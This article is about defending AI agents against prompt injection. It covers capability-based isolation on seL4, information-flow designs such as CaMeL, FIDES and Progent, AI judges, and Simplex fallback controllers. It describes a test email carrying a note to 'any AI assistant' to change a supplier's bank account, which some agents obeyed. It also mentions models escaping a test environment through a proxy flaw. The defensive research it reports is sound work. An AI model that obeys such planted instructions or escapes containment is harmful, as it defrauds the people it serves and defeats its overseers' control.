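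Suppose slot 5 in the invoice agent's table holds a token for the port where the bank tool receives payment requests. To pay a supplier, the agent asks the kernel to send a message containing the payee and the amount through slot 5. The kernel looks up slot 5 in that agent's table, checks that the token allows sending, and delivers the message. If a prompt injection causes the agent to try slot 6 and slot 6 is empty, the kernel returns an error and delivers nothing. Guessing slot numbers doesn't help an attacker, because a number refers only to a slot in the caller's own table.

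When the system starts, the kernel gives the first program tokens for everything, and that program gives copies to other programs. A program that holds an original token can revoke it, which deletes every copy made from it.

The bank tool identifies its caller by the badge on the caller's token, a number that the agent cannot change. According to seL4's tutorial on messages, the badge belongs to the agent's copy of the token, not to the port. Five agents can therefore hold five differently numbered tokens for one port. The tool looks up the number in a table, which might list badge 3 as the approval agent, and never reads a name from the message.

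Stopping one agent while the rest keep working takes two more mechanisms. One is seL4's budget of processor time. Alhindi gave each agent 20 milliseconds per period, and once an agent has used that up, the kernel doesn't run it again until the next period. The tools run on their caller's budget, so a hijacked agent that floods the bank with calls uses up only its own time.

The other mechanism is a supervisor, a program that can halt any agent with a single call. The kernel also reports faults to the supervisor. If an agent tries to write to memory it may only read, the kernel halts it, and the supervisor leaves it halted. One of the agents, the coordinator, can use the supervisor to stop another agent. This is convenient, but an attacker who hijacked the coordinator could shut down the whole office. The company would do better to let only its staff use the supervisor to stop agents.

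### The accounts-payable team

In Alhindi's main example, five agents share roughly the same job that the invoice agent does alone. A coordinator takes requests from the user and keeps the bank's list of payees. An email agent reads messages from suppliers. An invoice agent compares each invoice with the firm's orders and receipts, an approval agent approves payments, and a payment agent makes them. The five tools are the inbox, the firm's records, a calculator, a ledger that agents can add to but not edit, and the bank.

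Each agent and each tool runs in its own protection domain, with its own memory and its own table of tokens. In many agent frameworks, everything runs in a single process, so one hijacked agent has the permissions of all the agents. With separate domains, the email agent holds only a token for the inbox, so it can't make a payment even if an email contains instructions to do so.

Alhindi split a tool into functions where access to the whole tool would be too much. The bank tool has four functions: showing the balance and other status, adding a payee, approving a payment and making a payment. The approval agent and the payment agent cannot do each other's jobs, so an attacker needs to control both to send money.

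Two agents that work together share two areas of memory, one for tasks and one for replies. One agent writes the tasks, and the other can only read them. The second agent writes the replies, and the first can only read those. Each agent therefore knows who wrote what it is reading, and agents without these shared areas have no direct way to send each other work. The agents can't call each other the way they call tools, because a call blocks the caller until the reply arrives, and an agent may need several minutes to reply.

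A short program in each agent's domain runs the usual agent loop, and the kernel allows or blocks the actions the model chooses. All the agents used gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

Alhindi built the team with Microkit, a toolkit for seL4 systems whose parts are all known in advance. The designer lists the programs, connections and shared memory in a file, and nobody can add to them once the system has started. According to seL4's *Microkit User Manual (v2.3.0)*, a program cannot even refer to another program unless a channel connects them. So before any agent runs, the designer can work out what each one can reach. But the full list of tokens and objects is 60,207 lines, too long to read carefully, so Alhindi wrote a program to check it.

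### The Rule of Two and the whole-team check

The check builds on a rule of thumb from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or send information out.

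An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find something valuable and act on it. If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check on them. It warns that people may confirm approval requests without reading them, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

The company's original invoice agent has all three properties. Each of the five agents in Alhindi's team does part of the job and has at most two. Splitting the job this way may not solve the problem, because the agents pass text to one another, and that text can include an instruction hidden in an email.

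Alhindi's check treats the team as a graph, with the agents as its points. It first lists, for each agent *a*, the set F(*a*) of functions that the agent's tokens allow it to call. The designer has labelled each function U if it returns untrusted text, P if it returns private data, and C if it changes something or sends information out.

Next, the check draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever text can pass between them. This happens if the first agent writes to shared memory that the second one reads, or if it writes to a tool that the second one reads from, such as the ledger. By following the arrows from every agent that has a U function, the check finds R(U), the set of agents that untrusted text can reach. It finds R(P), the set that private data can reach, in the same way. The team fails if

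there is an agent *a* in both R(U) and R(P) such that F(*a*) contains a C function.

In other words, the team fails if untrusted text and private data can both reach some agent that is able to act. The accounts-payable team fails four times over:

| Agent | Untrusted text (U) | Private data (P) | Able to change (C) | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Inbox | – | – | Passes | Passes |
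| Invoice | – | Records | Ledger | Passes | Fails |
| Coordinator | – | Bank status | Payees, ledger, stopping agents | Passes | Fails |
| Approval | – | Records | Approvals, ledger | Passes | Fails |
| Payment | – | Bank status | Payments, ledger | Passes | Fails |

The email agent's replies carry email text to the invoice agent, whose replies carry it to the coordinator. The invoice agent also writes notes in the ledger, where the approval and payment agents read them.

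Every link carries text in both directions, so if links connect all the agents in a team, text from any agent can reach every other. The check is as strict with such a team as with a single agent, and the team fails if its members together have all three properties. The check shows where text could go, but not how likely a model is to pass on or obey an instruction.

Its main strength is that the arrows come from the same files that determine what the kernel allows, so an agent can't use a connection that the graph leaves out. The labels are less certain because the designer writes them, and the team would pass if someone wrongly labelled the inbox as trusted.

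### Forty runs with a malicious invoice

Alhindi fixed the team by replacing the email agent with an extractor, a small program without a language model. It reads each email and returns only the invoice number, the order number, the total and the supplier, or reports that the email isn't an invoice. Because the check counts this output as safe, the new team passes, and the extractor becomes part of the trusted computing base. If the extractor accepted any text as a supplier's name, an attacker could hide an instruction there, and the graph would not show the problem.

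Alhindi then attacked both teams with the same email. To imitate an attacker who controls a supplier's email account, Alhindi gave it the address that the supplier normally writes from. It contained a genuine invoice for office chairs that matched an order in the records. The email also announced a new bank account, and a note to "any AI assistant" asked it to update the account before approving the invoice. The mailbox to be processed also held legitimate invoices from two other suppliers. In each run, the user asked the coordinator to process the mailbox.

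The original team passed the note on to the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs. In 7 of them the coordinator changed the supplier's account, and in one of those it also replaced the other two suppliers' accounts. The attacker received no money, because the approval agent had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. The next payment to that supplier would have gone to the attacker.

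In 40 runs of the redesigned team, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. If the two teams were equally vulnerable, a split of 7 to 0 would occur only about 1% of the time. Forty clean runs alone can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 7%. The better reason to trust the new team is that the note can't reach an agent as long as the extractor works.

The redesign has a drawback that the test didn't measure. If the supplier really had changed banks, the new team would not have learned about it from the email, and someone on the staff would have had to update the account. That is probably how a company should handle such a change anyway. A parser also works only when a team needs a few fixed fields. A team that answers customers' letters has to read them, so its designer would have to remove private data, the power to act or some of the links instead.

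### The AgentDojo test

One attack on one team is little evidence about attacks in general, so Alhindi also used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of simulated tasks and attacks. It has four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting includes tasks that the user gives the agent, such as paying a bill, and goals for the attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. A test case combines one task with one goal and hides the attacker's instruction in data that the agent reads during the task. Ordinary code then checks the simulated setting to determine whether the agent completed the task and whether the attack succeeded. Some earlier benchmarks used a language model for this check, but an injection could fool that model too.

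Alhindi tested the agent in a simulated bank, with 16 tasks and 9 attacker goals, and a simulated Slack, with 21 tasks and 5 attacker goals. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 249 attack cases, and Alhindi ran each one three times. The agent ran in a protection domain on seL4, while the simulated world stayed outside. To call a function, the agent needed a token for it.

One setup gave the agent tokens for every function, and the other gave it only those its current task required. The model saw the full list of functions in both setups, so a fooled model could still try to call one it had no token for. Attacks succeeded in 358 of 747 runs (48%) with all the tokens and in 52 (7%) with the task-specific ones. The kernel refused 2,095 calls. Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself, since attacks on the ordinary version of AgentDojo succeeded 52% of the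 time.

The 7% depends partly on the model, which does not always follow an injection or carry it out correctly. To test the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent's code, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that did the user's task and then made every call the attacker needed. With all the tokens, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With task-specific tokens, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248, or 73%. It blocked 80% of the attacks on Slack but only 68% of those on the bank, probably because many banking tasks need the payment function.

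So the restrictions stop about three-quarters of these attacks, and the rest of the improvement depends on how the model behaves. All 67 attacks that got past the kernel used only functions that the task needed. A token for making payments, for example, doesn't limit who receives the money. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about credentials, which may give an agent access to a system without determining which actions it should take there.

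Software without a special kernel can produce similar figures when the model is fooled. Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the tools for its task before it read any outside text, and withheld the others. Attacks then succeeded in 7.5% of cases across all four settings. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. Its capability tokens are digitally signed messages, each valid for a short time and a limited number of calls. In the banking example, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. In single runs over all four settings, successful attacks fell from 46% to 5% with GPT-4o and from 33% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. The gateway also checks where a payee's name came from, so permissions alone do not account for the improvement.

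seL4 could provide a stronger reason to believe that the restrictions will hold. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker cannot bypass their gateway. That is a strong assumption if the gateway runs on a kernel like Linux, where AI tools are now finding many flaws. Alhindi mentions a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the proxy that was their only way out.

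### What the restrictions cost

Without an attack, the agent completed 68% of the 37 tasks when it held every token and 58% when it held only the task-specific ones. A task could fail because the model chose a function that the task didn't strictly need and the kernel refused the call. Under attack, the agent completed 46% with every token and 43% with only the task-specific ones. Alhindi concludes that the protection did not significantly reduce task completion in either case.

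The drop from 68% to 58% has a p-value of 0.267, which means that if the restrictions had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 27% of the time. The result therefore rules out neither chance nor a real decline caused by the restrictions.

With only 37 tasks, the test could easily miss a real drop in the number the agent completes. For the attacks, Alhindi used a sign test, which counts how many cases changed in each direction and ignores those that stayed the same. If the same test produced the p-value of 0.267, nine tasks went worse with the restrictions, four went better and 24 did not change. At least 11 of the 13 that changed would have had to go worse for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The best estimate from this experiment is still a loss of ten points, or about one in seven of the tasks that the agent could otherwise complete.

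Larger tests suggest that losses of this size are real. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, and their gateway lowered scores by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tested another software gateway with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 attack cases, three times each. The share of users' tasks completed fell by 13.9 points when the gateway refused every action that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved them. In the largest group of tasks, the smaller loss was 9.6 points, while scores typically varied by less than half a point from run to run. Both gateways enforce more rules than Alhindi's tokens do, so these figures don't measure the loss from tokens alone.

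The drawback found in Alhindi's test may be partly avoidable. The model saw every function to keep the two setups comparable, but a company could show each agent only the functions it is permitted to call. The model would then have less reason to attempt calls the kernel would refuse.

### Limits of the experiment

Newer models are often harder to fool than gpt-4o-mini. Muruaga cites a competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. In another benchmark, though, it ranged from 13% to 43%. When a model resists most attacks by itself, there are fewer left for restrictions to prevent. The 73% from the worst-case test does not depend on the model, but like the other results, it covers only two of AgentDojo's four settings.

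The choice of permissions probably matters more. AgentDojo includes a reference solution for each task, and Alhindi gave the agent exactly the functions the solution uses. Nobody has such a solution when a real request arrives. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent typically has access to all its tools whatever the task. They add that no developer is there to write a policy for each request, only a user who may know nothing about security. If someone set the permissions in advance, they would have to cover every request the agent might receive, and more attacks would then get through. Alhindi calls the test a best case for this reason. An accounts office is easier than most settings because its work changes little from day to day.

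The system was also a prototype, run on an emulated processor with a debugging version of seL4 that the kernel's proofs don't cover. seL4's manual gives 2027 as the target for proving the configuration that Microkit uses on this type of processor. Besides the kernel, the trusted computing base includes the tools, the drivers, the supervisor, the program that generates the system's files, and a relay outside seL4 that passes every conversation to the model. Most existing agent software can't run in a protection domain without changes, so Alhindi wrote the agents in a small version of Python and the tools in C.

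Finally, the whole-team check works only if the full team is defined before the system starts. Microkit allows at most 63 protection domains, and the accounts-payable team already uses 22, half of them for drivers and networking. Many agent systems create new agents as they work, which Microkit does not allow. seL4 itself does, since programs can pass on and revoke tokens while the system runs, but there would be no finished list to check beforehand. A different analysis might still be possible. *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* (Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone) proves that the spread of permissions is decidable in a simplified model of seL4, meaning that a program can always determine whether one part of the system could ever gain access to another.

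Muruaga's gateway instead checks combinations of actions while the agents work. It records what they have done in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. To simulate a hijacked model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the gateway and never with it.

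This protection depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 40% of the attempts succeeded. The record also resets with each session, so an attacker can read the document in one session and send it in the next.

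## Judging whether a permitted action is the right one

Permission to send money does not determine who should receive it, so Alhindi's capability tokens alone could not stop every attack. The invoice agent's core partly closes this gap with a list of approved accounts, which works because an accounts office pays the same suppliers month after month. Other work has no such list. For example, a manager might tell an assistant to pay a new caterer's bill that arrived by email this morning. The account number appears only in that email, and an instruction hidden there could supply a different one. A core that checks only the permission and the amount would approve either payment.

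Email has the same problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once an agent is allowed to send it, an injected instruction can leak data in a plausible-looking message. Marking data as public or confidential is not enough, because a public summary can still go to the wrong person, as Shivakumar, Priya and Gao note in *Agenra* (2026).

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, uses two language models and an interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

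1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It sees no emails, files or web pages.
2. The interpreter runs the program, and only the interpreter can call tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, a second model reads the email and returns a value, such as a name or an amount. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees what it returns.
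4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written for that tool inspects the tags and allows or refuses the call.

For the caterer's bill, the program would find the email, extract the account number and amount, and pay. An instruction hidden in the email could not add a second payment, because the program is written before the second model reads the email. It could make that model return the fraudster's account number, but a rule against taking the payee from untrusted text would block the payment. The rule would also block a legitimate payment, since the caterer's real account number comes from the same email, so the manager would have to confirm it.

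The invoice agent could avoid this. Its program could start from the company's own list of unpaid orders, take the account and amount from there, and use the inbox only to check that an invoice has arrived. At worst, a fake invoice would then trigger early payment of a genuine order.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, using five models and an extended version of the AgentDojo benchmark. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The researchers set no rules for tool calls, so the improvement came from planning in advance. Protecting each agent separately was not quite enough, because one agent's output can become another's instructions. A version that keeps instructions and untrusted data apart between agents reduced the success rate to 0.0%.

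Using CaMeL greatly reduces the number of tasks completed. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49 of them, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. The security rules caused only some of the failures. In 22 cases, under both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it, the program did not do what the user wanted, and a stronger planning model would probably do better. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that this reduction gets smaller as models improve. Some of it should remain, though, because nobody can write a program in advance for "do whatever Ana's email asks".

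*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a test with newly generated attacks. CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% but scored only 27.5% on completing tasks. PromptArmor, a filter for incoming text, let through 7.5% of attacks and scored 90%. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in security may be one successful attack for CaMeL against three for PromptArmor.

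Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the program before it runs. It can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before a drastic action, which are hard to express in CaMeL's rules for single calls. In one test, it caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can check.

### FIDES: labelling what the agent reads

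FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planning model react to what it reads but restricts what it can do afterwards. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. For a text that combines *x* and *y*,

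readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a price list, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two basic rules use these labels. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the conversation that led to it and the values it uses are all trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

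Under the first rule, a single email in the conversation would block every later payment. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name such as "email 1", which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. The planning model can also ask a second model, which has no tools, about the hidden text. It can open the text itself if necessary, but the core then blocks its payments. Costa and colleagues suggest an exception for very short answers. A yes or no carries so little information that a company might let the planning model act on it.

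In tests of FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding the text reduced this to 21, and enforcing the rules as well reduced it to zero. The table gives the share of tasks completed without attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
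| Bank | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Most travel tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text, so the rules don't reduce how many travel tasks the ordinary agent completes, but GPT-4o struggled to work with hidden text. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what the manager wants done with the caterer's bill. The rules in these tests did not require trusted arguments, so a rule strict enough for payments would probably block more tasks.

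Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparing such systems with an unrestricted agent. They say that in practice a company would make an agent without these protections ask a person before every consequential action. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, that agent completed 24.3% of tasks with no human help, FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, completed 59.1%. Prudentia tells the planning model which rules apply, so that the model can avoid opening text it does not need. It can also ask the user to vouch for an email once instead of approving ten separate actions based on it.

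*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a newer successor, applies labels to shell commands, the typed instructions that let an agent run almost any program. Nobody can reliably predict what such a command will do, so FLOWSH runs it in isolation, observes which files and sites it reads, and holds back its changes until the rules allow them. It also stores labels with the files, so a confidential document is still labelled confidential in the next session.

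Kim and colleagues used GPT-6.2 Sol and assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the malicious text. With no person to approve exceptions, none of 40 attacks succeeded against FLOWSH, while all 51 attacks succeeded against an unrestricted agent. FLOWSH completed 58.8% of office-type tasks, compared with 94.1% for the unrestricted agent. Almost all the additional failures were on tasks that mix untrusted text with private data, as the invoice agent's job does, and FLOWSH completed 6 of 27 runs of these tasks.

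With a person available, it finished 21 of those 27 runs and 88.2% of all runs, with a little over one approval per completed task. The person in this test was simulated and never made a mistake, but real approvers are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users accept about 93% of permission requests from its coding tool and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

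### Progent: checking the arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules about the tool and its arguments, but does not track where data came from. A rule might allow payments only to one account and only up to €1,800. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow one, and the checker refuses any call that no rule covers.

Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them. It produces the first set from the user's request, before it has read anything an attacker could have written. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current rules *P* allow, the system adopts new rules *P*′ automatically only when

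*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, checks the condition. For example, once the assistant has found a supplier's account in the company's records, the model can narrow "pay anyone" to "pay this account" without approval. If a malicious email later persuades the model to add a second account, the solver finds a payment that the new rules would allow but the old rules would have refused, so the change needs approval.

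Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the share of completed tasks about the same. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests approved every proposed extension automatically, to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5% when the first set of rules stayed unchanged, and zero with careful human review. Only 6% of changes were extensions, so a reviewer would have few to read.

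Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only actions the task requires, so Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks. Both steer the agent towards a different but real hotel, an action that is permitted but serves the attacker instead of the user.

*INFUSE* (2026) later adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through shell commands. Neither measurably improved security, and Progent reduced the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The results apply only to these adaptations, but they suggest that checking arguments works best when a tool has a few clearly defined ones, as a payment tool does. FLOWSH's approach of observing a command's effects looks more promising for the shell.

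People can also write more exact rules by hand. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of a report that an agent may send to Alice once. The address must come from a particular directory, and the text must come from a step that removes private fields. Their core enforces these rules, and its main functions have machine-checked proofs, but it cannot enforce a rule that someone forgot to write. One version of the policy did not specify where the text had to come from, so it allowed the agent to send Alice unrelated public text.

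Changing the rules can cause new mistakes. Suppose one line permits a single payment to Brown and the next a single payment to Adams. The agent can pay Adams first and then Brown. If the staff widen the first line to cover either supplier, paying Adams uses up that line, and the core then blocks the payment to Brown because the remaining line covers only Adams. The change also lets the agent pay Adams twice. Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for such changes and tried it on 51 of them. It approved all 21 that kept existing work going and none of the 30 that disrupted it.

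### An AI judge in the core

Another option is to have a language model inside the core judge each action. *ToolFence* (2026) describes such a judge, which receives one proposed tool call with its arguments, the user's original request and, where possible, a note of where each value came from. It must decide whether the request calls for this action, and refuse the action if unsure. AgentKernel already has models in its core, though mainly to screen text.

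The best argument for a judge is that written rules cannot cover open-ended work. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent asked to summarise an issue in a software project. It finds that the issue depends on another and sensibly summarises both. The agent has changed its task because of something it read, which is also how a prompt injection works. Whether the change is acceptable depends on who wrote the text, which a rule can check, and on how far the new action departs from the request, which takes judgement.

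*AgentTrust* (2026) tested fixed rules and four AI judges on a set of attacks that mostly depended on intent. The rules classified 48.1% of actions correctly, and the judges between 83.6% and 85.2%. The judges blocked almost nothing harmless, so nearly all their errors must have been harmful actions that they let through. On a separate set of 630 actions, rules alone missed 6.1% of harmful actions. Adding a judge that intervened only when confident reduced this to 0.9% without increasing false alarms.

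Christodorescu and colleagues say a system that relies on a model in this way has a "probabilistic and opaque" trusted computing base. A 0.9% miss rate is good for a filter but poor for a core, because an attacker can keep trying. The researchers add that a model has no sharp boundary between inputs it handles correctly and inputs it doesn't, so an attacker can search systematically for a harmless-looking input that changes its decision. They doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on such a base.

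A judge that sees only "pay the caterer's bill" and an account number cannot check whether the number is right. If it also reads the email, the attacker can write text in it aimed at the judge. ToolFence limits each excerpt of evidence to 400 characters, which reduces this exposure but also reduces the evidence available to the judge.

Even an honest request can be ambiguous. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), human reviewers agreed with an AI judge in 97% of sampled cases about whether an agent had exceeded its authority. The judge sometimes treated background information as permission where a person read the request more narrowly. For payments, that mistake would be more dangerous than reading a request too narrowly.

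As with any trained rule, the company would have to test the judge again after each retraining. The company could keep using an old version for as long as the developer offered it. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) recommends recording the exact model, prompt and settings, but warns that keeping the same version does not guarantee identical answers. *AGATE* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping language models out of its decisions. Its operator must declare in advance what each tool may do and which data needs protection.

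### What each option adds to the core

| Option | What the company has to trust | What it can decide | Who writes the rules | What forces a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payee list and limit | A few comparisons | Whether the account and amount are allowed | Staff | A new supplier or limit |
| CaMeL | Interpreter, source tags, planning model | Whether the payee came from a trusted source | Developers, for each tool | A new tool |
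| FIDES | Label tracking, labels on all data, planning model | Whether untrusted text influenced the action, and who may read what it sends | Developers, for each tool and data source | A new tool or data source |
| Progent | Rule checker, solver, rule-writing model, approver | Whether the call fits this task's rules | A model, with approval for extensions | Every task |
| AI judge | The whole model and its prompt | Whether the action seems to serve the request | Developers, in general terms | Every retraining |

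CaMeL, FIDES and Progent do not completely remove AI models from the trusted computing base. If CaMeL's planning model misunderstands the manager and writes a program that pays the wrong bill, the rules may well allow the payment. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks cannot catch such mistakes. The advantage is that these models do their most sensitive work before reading anything an attacker wrote, or lose privileges once they have read it.

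Progent's rules change most often, but its checker and solver can stay the same for years. CaMeL's interpreter and FIDES's label tracking can also stay fixed while developers add rules for new tools. An AI judge can't separate mechanism from policy in this way, because the same weights contain both. Retraining it to recognise a new kind of fraud could also change its decisions about ordinary invoices.

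How much the company has to trust a judge depends on whether the judge can allow blocked actions or only refuse permitted ones. In *APPA* (2026), fixed label checks come first, and a person, a written rule or an AI judge can then make an exception for one exact call. A judge that can grant exceptions belongs to the trusted computing base. If a judge can only refuse, the company can run it outside the core, like a content filter. It could read the caterer's whole email, compare the bill with the original quote and hold a payment that looked wrong. If a hidden instruction fooled it, the payment would still need the manager's confirmation, because the account number came from an email.

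## A simple controller that takes over from an experimental one

When the core refuses the caterer's payment, the money stays in the bank and nothing else has to happen. A flight computer can't just refuse a command from its autopilot, because the aircraft needs commands many times a second. The computer therefore needs a second source of commands that is known to be safe.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described such a design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001). A complex controller does the job while a simple one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple one before the system reaches a state it can't recover from. The aim is in the title of an earlier report by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*.

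*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but simple enough to prove correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to prove correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The answer is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

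A flight command is harder to check because the best command may be unknown. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command.

### One control cycle

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a recoverable state as one from which the simple controller, if it took over, would keep the system within its limits from then on. In each cycle:

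1. Sensors measure the current state.
2. The complex controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state at the end of the cycle if that command goes through.
4. If that state is recoverable, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise it uses the simple controller's command.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car driving towards a wall. At 100 miles per hour and two feet from the wall, the car has not hit anything yet, but it can't avoid doing so. If *v* is its speed, *d* its distance from the wall and *a* the rate at which its brakes can slow it, the car is in a recoverable state when

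*v*² / 2*a* ≤ *d*.

Suppose the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance from a speed of *v* metres per second is *v*²/10 metres. Each cycle lasts half a second, and the simple controller's only action is to brake fully.

| Cycle | Distance and speed now | Proposed command | Predicted distance and speed | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
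| 1 | 60 m, 20 m/s | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 49.75 m, 21 m/s | 44.1 m | Accelerates |
| 2 | 49.75 m, 21 m/s | Hold speed | 39.25 m, 21 m/s | 44.1 m | Brakes |
| 3 | 39.9 m, 18.5 m/s | Hold speed | 30.6 m, 18.5 m/s | 34.2 m | Brakes |

If the brakes stay on, the car stops 5.65 metres from the wall. Some monitors return control to the complex controller as soon as that is safe, while others prevent rapid switching by waiting for a separate release condition.

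The monitor's check doesn't depend on how the complex controller computes its command, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can change that controller without verifying the monitor again. But they must update the monitor if the car's behavior changes. On a wet road, the brakes might manage only 3 m/s². A monitor still set for 5 m/s² would allow the first command, and the car would hit the wall at about 12 m/s, even with its brakes fully on.

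Always assuming wet roads would be safe, but on dry days it would keep the car farther from walls than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that simple precomputed conditions can become too conservative in this way.

The monitor also depends on its sensors. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, worked with model cars that sometimes collided because a camera system mismeasured their positions. In Crenshaw's Simplex version, the camera system also outputs a confidence level for a car's position, and the car stops if that level is too low.

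Simplex originally protected only against faults in the complex controller. The simple controller and the monitor both have to run correctly, so any operating system or processor they depend on is part of the trusted computing base.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Effort spent on a fallback is no longer available for the main controller. Lecture slides based on Sha's work, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give a model for comparing the options. The probability that a piece of software runs for a time *t* without failing is

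*R* = e^(−*kCt*/*E*),

where *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. Doubling the complexity has the same effect as halving the effort.

Suppose a complex controller that gets the whole budget fails once every 10 years on average. If its complexity and the budget are both set to 1, then *k* is 0.1 per year. The slides use a fallback with a complexity of 0.1. If each controller gets half the budget, the complex one has an 18.1% chance of failing within a year and the fallback has a 2.0% chance. The chance that both fail is 18.1% × 2.0%, or about 0.4%.

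| Use of the budget | Chance of a year without system failure |
|---|---|
| One complex controller | 90.5% |
| Three complex controllers that vote, a third each | 83.3% |
| Complex controller 90%, fallback 10% | 99.0% |
| Complex controller 50%, fallback 50% | 99.6% |
| Complex controller 80%, fallback 10%, monitor 10% | 89.5% |
| Complex controller 30%, fallback 30%, monitor 40% | 96.6% |

Three complex controllers do worse than one because each gets too little effort. A fallback helps because simple software needs much less effort. But the 99.0% and 99.6% figures are for a perfect monitor that requires no effort. The last two rows are for a monitor as complex as the fallback, where any fault in the monitor brings down the whole system. If only a tenth of the effort goes to the monitor, the system does slightly worse than one with no fallback.

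The percentages are only illustrative, because the formula is based on general observations about software, not measured failure rates. The calculation also assumes that the controllers fail independently. If the fallback for an AI agent were another language model, one hidden instruction might make both fail.

### The record in flight

The Boeing 777 has a fallback of this kind. According to Sha, its normal controller is sophisticated software written for the 777, and its secondary controller is based on control laws from the 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle. This gives some support to a rarely changed core, since the older control laws had been tested in long service, although on a different aircraft.

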